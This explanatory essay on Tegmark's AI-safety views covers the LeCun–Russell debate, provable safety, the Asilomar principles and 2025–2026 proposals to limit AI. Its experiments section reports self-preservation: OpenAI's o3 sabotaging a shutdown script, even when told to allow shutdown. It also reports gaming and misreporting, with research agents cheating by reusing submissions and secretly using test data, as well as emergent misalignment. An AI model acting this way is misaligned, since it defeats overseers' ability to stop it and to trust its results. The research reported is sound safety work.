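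LeCun therefore has to assume that designers can anticipate the dangerous options or correct the objective before one they missed does serious harm. He said that correcting machines should be easier than correcting people, because engineers can alter a machine's objective directly. As further protection, he suggested a second AI built solely to stop the first. Russell has to assume that some gap will remain and that a powerful system will find it. He also has to assume that the system plans, has goals in the real world and knows that people can switch it off. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project, fairly objects to Omohundro's chess example that an ordinary chess program searches only over chess moves, so extra computing power won't lead it to consider defending its power cable.

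LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof that a capable company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. The example also supports LeCun, since Facebook noticed the problem and changed the objective, but it doesn't show what would happen with a system able to resist the change. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, thought LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell wasn't willing to risk humanity's existence on the remaining 0.1%.

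### What experiments on AI models have found

In 2025 researchers tested parts of this dispute on language models. For *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. The retrained model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the examples contained the same code but the users explained that they wanted it for a security class. This resembles the firefighter problem, because the first set of examples showed what to do but did not give the reason for it.

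*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), by Rauno Arike and colleagues, tested whether models keep an assigned goal in a simulated trading job when later exposed to competing aims. The best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, or roughly 75,000 words, but all the models drifted to some extent. The drift was related to a growing tendency to copy patterns from earlier in the text, a more mundane cause than the philosophical disillusionment Tegmark imagined.

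Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether models would resist being shut down. It asked them to solve a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they could finish. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7. The models had no evolved fear of death, so this result counts against LeCun's first argument, but the drop from 79 to 7 shows that even a simple safeguard helps a great deal.

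It is less clear that o3 was protecting itself to achieve its goal. It may simply have treated the shutdown as an obstacle to its task. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found that similar behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro vanished once the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority. These models are old by late-2026 standards, and the exact rates may not apply to newer ones.

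Researchers have made progress on fixing bad behaviour once they can measure it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried them on small open models and built on each other's results. The score combined several tests, and a method had to improve on all of them to score above zero.

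The top method for each of the ten failures also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. On the seven failures for which experienced safety researchers had submitted ideas, the agents beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

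The agents sometimes misapplied their own goal by cheating, which happened in about 38 of 1,601 monitored runs (2.4%). For example, they resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score or secretly used test data. The researchers caught and excluded these runs. The study is good evidence that developers can train away a failure they know how to measure. It provides less evidence about Tegmark's third problem, since nobody tested whether the improvements would last while a model redesigned itself.

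### Mathematical proofs of safety

Tegmark wants stronger assurance than good test results. He told Fridman that he would trust a self-driving car more if someone had proved that it would never swerve into oncoming traffic than if it had merely never crashed. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) extend this idea to powerful AI in general. In *Provably safe systems*, they argue that such AI should run only as software with a mathematical proof that it meets stated safety requirements. Secure hardware would check the proof and would not run anything without one. A DNA synthesiser, for instance, would not operate without a proof that doing so was safe.

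People wouldn't have to trust the AI that wrote the software, because proofs can be very hard to find but are easy to check. One checker for advanced mathematics is only 300 lines long. However clever an AI is, it can't prove something false to a checker that works correctly. AI can also make the search manageable by splitting a proof into parts. If finding a proof of length *n* takes 2ⁿ steps, one of length 40 takes about a trillion, while two of length 20 take about two million in total.

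Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect the final software to be a neural network, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. They want to use neural networks to discover useful knowledge and then extract it into ordinary code. Tegmark's group at MIT had already written a program that rediscovered 100 physics formulas from tables of data. Extracting everything a large language model has learned would be vastly harder, and they concede that an AI may need to be at least an AGI before it can explain its own knowledge this way, by which time it might be too late.

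Progress on writing verified software has been faster. In *vericoding*, AI writes code together with a proof that the code meets a formal specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, contains 12,504 such specifications. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in a verified form of Rust and 27% in Lean. On an older Dafny test, in which models only had to help verify existing code, the best score had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. Tegmark and Omohundro were right to expect finding proofs to get much easier, given what AI has since done in mathematics.

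But these tests mostly cover the part of the proposal that was easiest to specify. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) surveys the main benchmarks, which range from proving theorems and repairing small proofs to writing whole verified programs. They measure whether a program matches a precise description, but none requires a proof that a general-purpose AI will be safe around people.

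*On Controllability of AI* (2020), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe AGI is feasible. A proof about a machine in the real world relies on assumptions about physics and the machine's surroundings, and it may be worthless if those are wrong. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise part of this problem and list tamper-proof hardware and reliable sensors among the things researchers still need to develop.

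They also argue that if no proof of safety exists, there must be a way for the system to fail, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it. This is a good reason to want proofs, but a proof can exist and still be too long for anyone to find. A proof also guarantees only the requirements in its specification. They suggest beginning with simple ones, such as making it impossible to enter a computer without valid credentials. Software could meet that requirement and still admit a thief with a stolen password. Similarly, a self-driving car could be proven to take the fastest possible route to the airport and still make its passenger vomit on the way.

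## The Asilomar principles and the questions from Google staff

Technical research can't decide who should profit from AI or whether laboratories should race each other to build it. For those questions, Tegmark pointed to 23 principles from FLI's January 2017 conference. The epilogue of his book recounts the meeting, and he kept promoting the principles in his talks.

### How the conference chose 23 principles

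The conference ran from 5 to 8 January at Asilomar, on the California coast, and more than 100 people attended, according to *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) explains that the conference was a sequel to one FLI held in Puerto Rico in 2015.

Organisers at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) began by collecting opinions from published reports on AI. They merged the ones that overlapped, asked the attendees for comments and heavily revised the list. At Asilomar, small groups added new principles and sometimes wrote rival versions of the same one. FLI then surveyed the attendees on every version. According to FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), each principle on the final list had the support of at least 90% of participants.

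In a room of 100 people, any eleven could therefore block a principle, so the rule favours wording that hardly anyone could object to. The survey also measured support for each principle separately. If a different tenth of the room had objected to each principle, every participant would have rejected two or three of the 23, so nobody would have supported the whole list.

People who signed afterwards did endorse the list as a whole. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has 5,720 signatures, 1,797 of them from AI and robotics researchers. The signers include Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind.

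The first five principles are about research, including its goals, funding and culture. The next thirteen are about ethics and values, such as safety, privacy, human control and the sharing of benefits. The last five are about longer-term issues, including catastrophic risk and superintelligence.

Some signers had reservations. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the principle that people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, but it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was coming very soon. He was more worried about job losses and about terrorists using AI. Roman Yampolskiy defended the principle by comparing it to cryptography, where researchers prepare for the worst case, and thought people would still be in great shape if the worst never came. That isn't quite right if the preparations take money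 and attention away from the problems that worried Weld. But the principle gives no date, so Weld was objecting more to its emphasis than to its content.

### Weapons, wealth and safety research

One of the three principles Tegmark picked out in his TED talk was to avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding. He argued that biology and chemistry bring more cures than new ways to kill because biologists and chemists pushed for bans on biological and chemical weapons, and he hoped AI researchers would do the same for autonomous weapons. Musk and more than a hundred other founders of AI and robotics companies had appealed to the United Nations about these weapons in August 2017, the week Science Friday interviewed Tegmark.

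Earlier weapons bans have a mixed record. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme to develop and produce them. A ban on autonomous weapons would be even harder to verify, because a remotely piloted drone may need only new software to become autonomous. Still, the earlier bans made those weapons disreputable, which is part of what Tegmark wanted.

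Toby Walsh, an AI professor who signed the principles, worried about weapons that were already feasible. He expected armies to use "stupid AI" that couldn't tell civilians from combatants. His concern is a good reason to act without waiting for superintelligence, though that reason gets weaker as the weapons become more accurate. Governments have moved slowly. In September 2026, ministers and UN officials were still calling on states to start negotiating a treaty, at a forum that the Future of Life Institute co-sponsored.

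Tegmark also stressed the principle that everyone should share in the wealth AI creates. He said people should be ashamed if AI made the economy far bigger and they still couldn't divide the gains so that everyone was better off. Yoshua Bengio gave another reason, that people are more likely to misuse AI in a violent and unequal world. But the principle doesn't mention taxes, a basic income or public ownership, so a company could claim to follow it by offering a free chatbot.

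In the book, Tegmark advises young people to choose work that needs social skills or creativity, or that takes place in unpredictable surroundings. His list of relatively safe jobs includes programming, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Choosing a career carefully therefore looks like a poor substitute for a policy on sharing the gains from AI.

Tegmark told his TED audience that people need far more reliable machines before they put AI in charge of infrastructure. FLI had been funding safety research since 2015, when it gave about $7 million to 37 projects, mostly with Musk's money. The principle on funding lists questions for researchers, such as how to stop AI from malfunctioning and how to update the law. It sets no amount, so a company could satisfy it by spending a thousandth of its research budget on safety.

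### Races and self-improving systems

Another principle is that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. An example with invented numbers shows why goodwill may not be enough. Suppose two competing companies each want only to be first without causing a disaster. If both are careful, each has a 50% chance of being first and the risk of disaster is 2%, so each company's chance of success is 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49.

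If only one company cuts corners, its chance of being first rises to 80% and the risk of disaster rises to 10%. It then has a 72% chance of success, and its careful rival has an 18% chance. If both cut corners, the risk of disaster is 20% and each has a 40% chance of success. Each company does better by cutting corners whatever the other does, but when both do so, both are worse off than if they had both been careful.

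A promise to cooperate helps little here unless each company can check that the other is keeping it, or someone punishes cheating. Better evidence of danger could also help. If one company's carelessness raised the risk to 40% instead of 10%, that company would succeed with a probability of only 0.48, and neither would gain by being the first to cut corners.

The principle on self-improvement calls for "strict safety and control measures" on AI designed to improve or copy itself in a way that could lead to very rapid growth. The danger is that each version could build the next before people have time to examine it. The word "designed" may leave a gap, because laboratories now use general-purpose models to write code and do research for later models. AI can therefore help improve AI without anyone designing a system that rewrites itself.

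### Whether the principles bind anyone

Signatories of the principles did not have to change anything, and there is no penalty for breaking them. Most of the principles are too general for an outsider to tell whether a company has broken them. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute itself concluded that AI companies' safety practices fell short of their public commitments.

Supporters reply that shared norms make it easier to write laws later, because legislators can start from practices the field already accepts. When the Future of Life Institute defended its 2023 call for a pause, it cited an earlier 1975 conference at Asilomar. Biologists had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because they feared it might be hazardous. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued safety rules that laboratories had to follow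 to receive its funding.

That case is encouraging, but the biologists had stopped specific experiments, and a public funder had power over many of the people doing them. In 2017, private companies already ran several of the leading AI laboratories.

The AI principles had some influence. California's legislature endorsed them in 2018, in a resolution without legal force. OpenAI's charter, published the same year, contained a more specific commitment on racing than anything at Asilomar. OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it, but OpenAI would still decide for itself whether a rival qualified.

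### Questions put to Tegmark

There seems to be no public transcript of the questions from Google staff or Tegmark's answers. Interviewers asked him other questions in 2017 and 2018.

Science Friday's interview in August 2017 covered how AI might change justice. In the book, Tegmark imagines "robojudges" that never get tired and treat everyone alike, but he worries that someone could hack them or that they couldn't explain their verdicts. The Asilomar principles call for explanations that a competent human authority can check. That may be hard to achieve, because a language model can give a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

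In a 2018 interview, Lex Fridman asked Tegmark whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the universe. Tegmark said that most people in his audiences think so, but he guessed that humans are the only species in the observable universe that has developed advanced technology. He thinks this gives humans a great responsibility, since nobody else would be left to continue if they destroyed themselves.

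His guess is reasonable. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, takes account of how little anyone knows about the origin of life, and puts the chance that humans are alone in the observable universe at between 39% and 85%. But people have plenty of reason to avoid extinction even if the universe is full of aliens.

Fridman also asked about consciousness. Tegmark thinks scientists can study it, and his book describes a possible test. A computer scans someone's brain and uses a theory of consciousness to predict what the person is aware of. If the computer predicts that they are aware of the process regulating their heartbeat, but they aren't, the theory is wrong. The test works because the person can report what they experience. It is much less useful for a language model, which has learned from human writing how people describe their feelings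 and could produce the same reports whether or not it felt anything.

### Google's weapons pledge

When Tegmark spoke at Google, the company was already working on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the US military. The work became public in March 2018. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported that thousands of employees signed a petition against the project in April and that dozens resigned in May. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June it published its own AI principles.

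Google listed seven objectives and four kinds of AI it would not design or deploy, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google's list was more specific than the Asilomar principles, and an outsider could at least tell if Google had built a missile guidance system. Software that analyzes drone footage is harder to judge, because it might help a soldier find a lost hiker or a target. Google also said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue.

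In February 2025 Google replaced the seven objectives with three broad aims covering innovation, responsibility and collaboration. The Boston Globe's *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* reported that Google had also removed the passage on applications it would not pursue. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Hassabis explained the revision in Google's *Responsible AI* without mentioning that Google had dropped the weapons pledge. They wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that "supports national security".

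There is a serious case for this, because if democratic countries need AI to defend themselves, they could end up weaker than their rivals if their best companies refuse to help and their rivals' companies don't. But each side in an arms race can reason the same way. Hassabis had also signed FLI's 2018 pledge on lethal autonomous weapons, whose signers agreed that people should never leave the decision to kill to a machine. Removing the company's ban doesn't break that pledge, and Google still says it will respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

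In February 2026, Google (2026) said the revised principles still guided its work. That month, the Future of Life Institute published Tegmark's response to an ultimatum from the US Department of War. He said that people's safety and basic rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and called on lawmakers to put the limits into law. Google's experience supports him, since its management withdrew a promise that thousands of employees had fought for.

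### From steering AI to stopping superintelligence

In 2017, Tegmark didn't want to stop AI. In his TED talk, he compared it to a rocket, which needs steering and a destination as well as power.

By March 2023, Tegmark wanted part of the field to pause. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It quoted the Asilomar principle that people should plan for advanced AI with care and resources to match its importance, and said this wasn't happening. It also said that the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, and that governments should impose it if the developers didn't agree quickly.

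The letter has 31,810 signatures, but The Decoder judged that it had no effect on the industry's pace. Musk signed it the same year he launched his own AI company, xAI. The Future of Life Institute had argued that a six-month pause was too short for other countries to catch up, though it conceded that solving the underlying problems would take longer than that.

In another interview with Fridman that April, Tegmark said AI had advanced faster than he had expected, and safety research and policy more slowly. This explains much of his change of mind. He had always described a race between the power of technology and people's wisdom in managing it, and he now thought wisdom was falling behind.

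FLI's next appeal, published on 22 October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that people could build it safely and control it, and the public strongly supported building it. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 initial signers, including Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The total later passed 134,000.

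Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, said it was not a ban in the usual sense but a demand for adequate safety measures. He is right that the signers leave a way to lift the ban, but they don't say who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus, or how much public support would be enough. Earlier surveys showed that researchers disagree widely about the risks, so the ban could last a very long time.

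At Asilomar, Tegmark and the other signers had agreed that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. In his TED talk he had recommended a future with a friendly, unconfined superintelligence. The 2025 statement doesn't rule that future out, but its supporters want proof of safety and public consent before anyone tries to build superintelligence. Tegmark had also stopped relying on developers to restrain themselves. FLI still supports AI tools for specific problems in areas such as health and energy.

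### Limits proposed in late 2026

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits of their own in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They want laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve.

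Unlike FLI, OpenAI considers it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". In a commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is too harsh if outsiders set the thresholds and can stop a company from crossing them, but fair if each company can declare its own safeguards adequate.

The laboratories would also need a way to measure how smart a model is. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower value means better predictions. For a passage of *n* words or word fragments, it is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*), where each *p* is the probability the model gave to the word or fragment that actually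 came next. If a model gives two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is (1/16)^(−1/2) = 4.

Perplexity is easy to calculate, and companies could compare models on the same hidden text. But it doesn't show clearly how a model's abilities compare with people's. Researchers at Redwood Research found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted the next word better than humans, though they were far less capable than people at most other things. A company can also make a model better at planning or using a computer without making it better at predicting text.

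Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a narrower limit on the same day in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. This sets a specific length of time for the kind of control that the Asilomar principle on self-improvement left vague. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the wait could grow over time.

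The mathematician Olle Häggström thought the offer was hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he considered a case in which self-improvement takes six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add only 84 days. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that Anthropic had also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Such delays are useful if researchers can find and fix problems in that time, but they don't stop a competitor from going ahead.

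A law could bind competitors too, at least within one country. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits. The magazine *Reason* objected that it would criminalise AI already in use. Other proposals in Congress would let a federal regulator block dangerous models without banning superintelligence outright, according to the newsletter *Transformer*. None of them had become law by early December.
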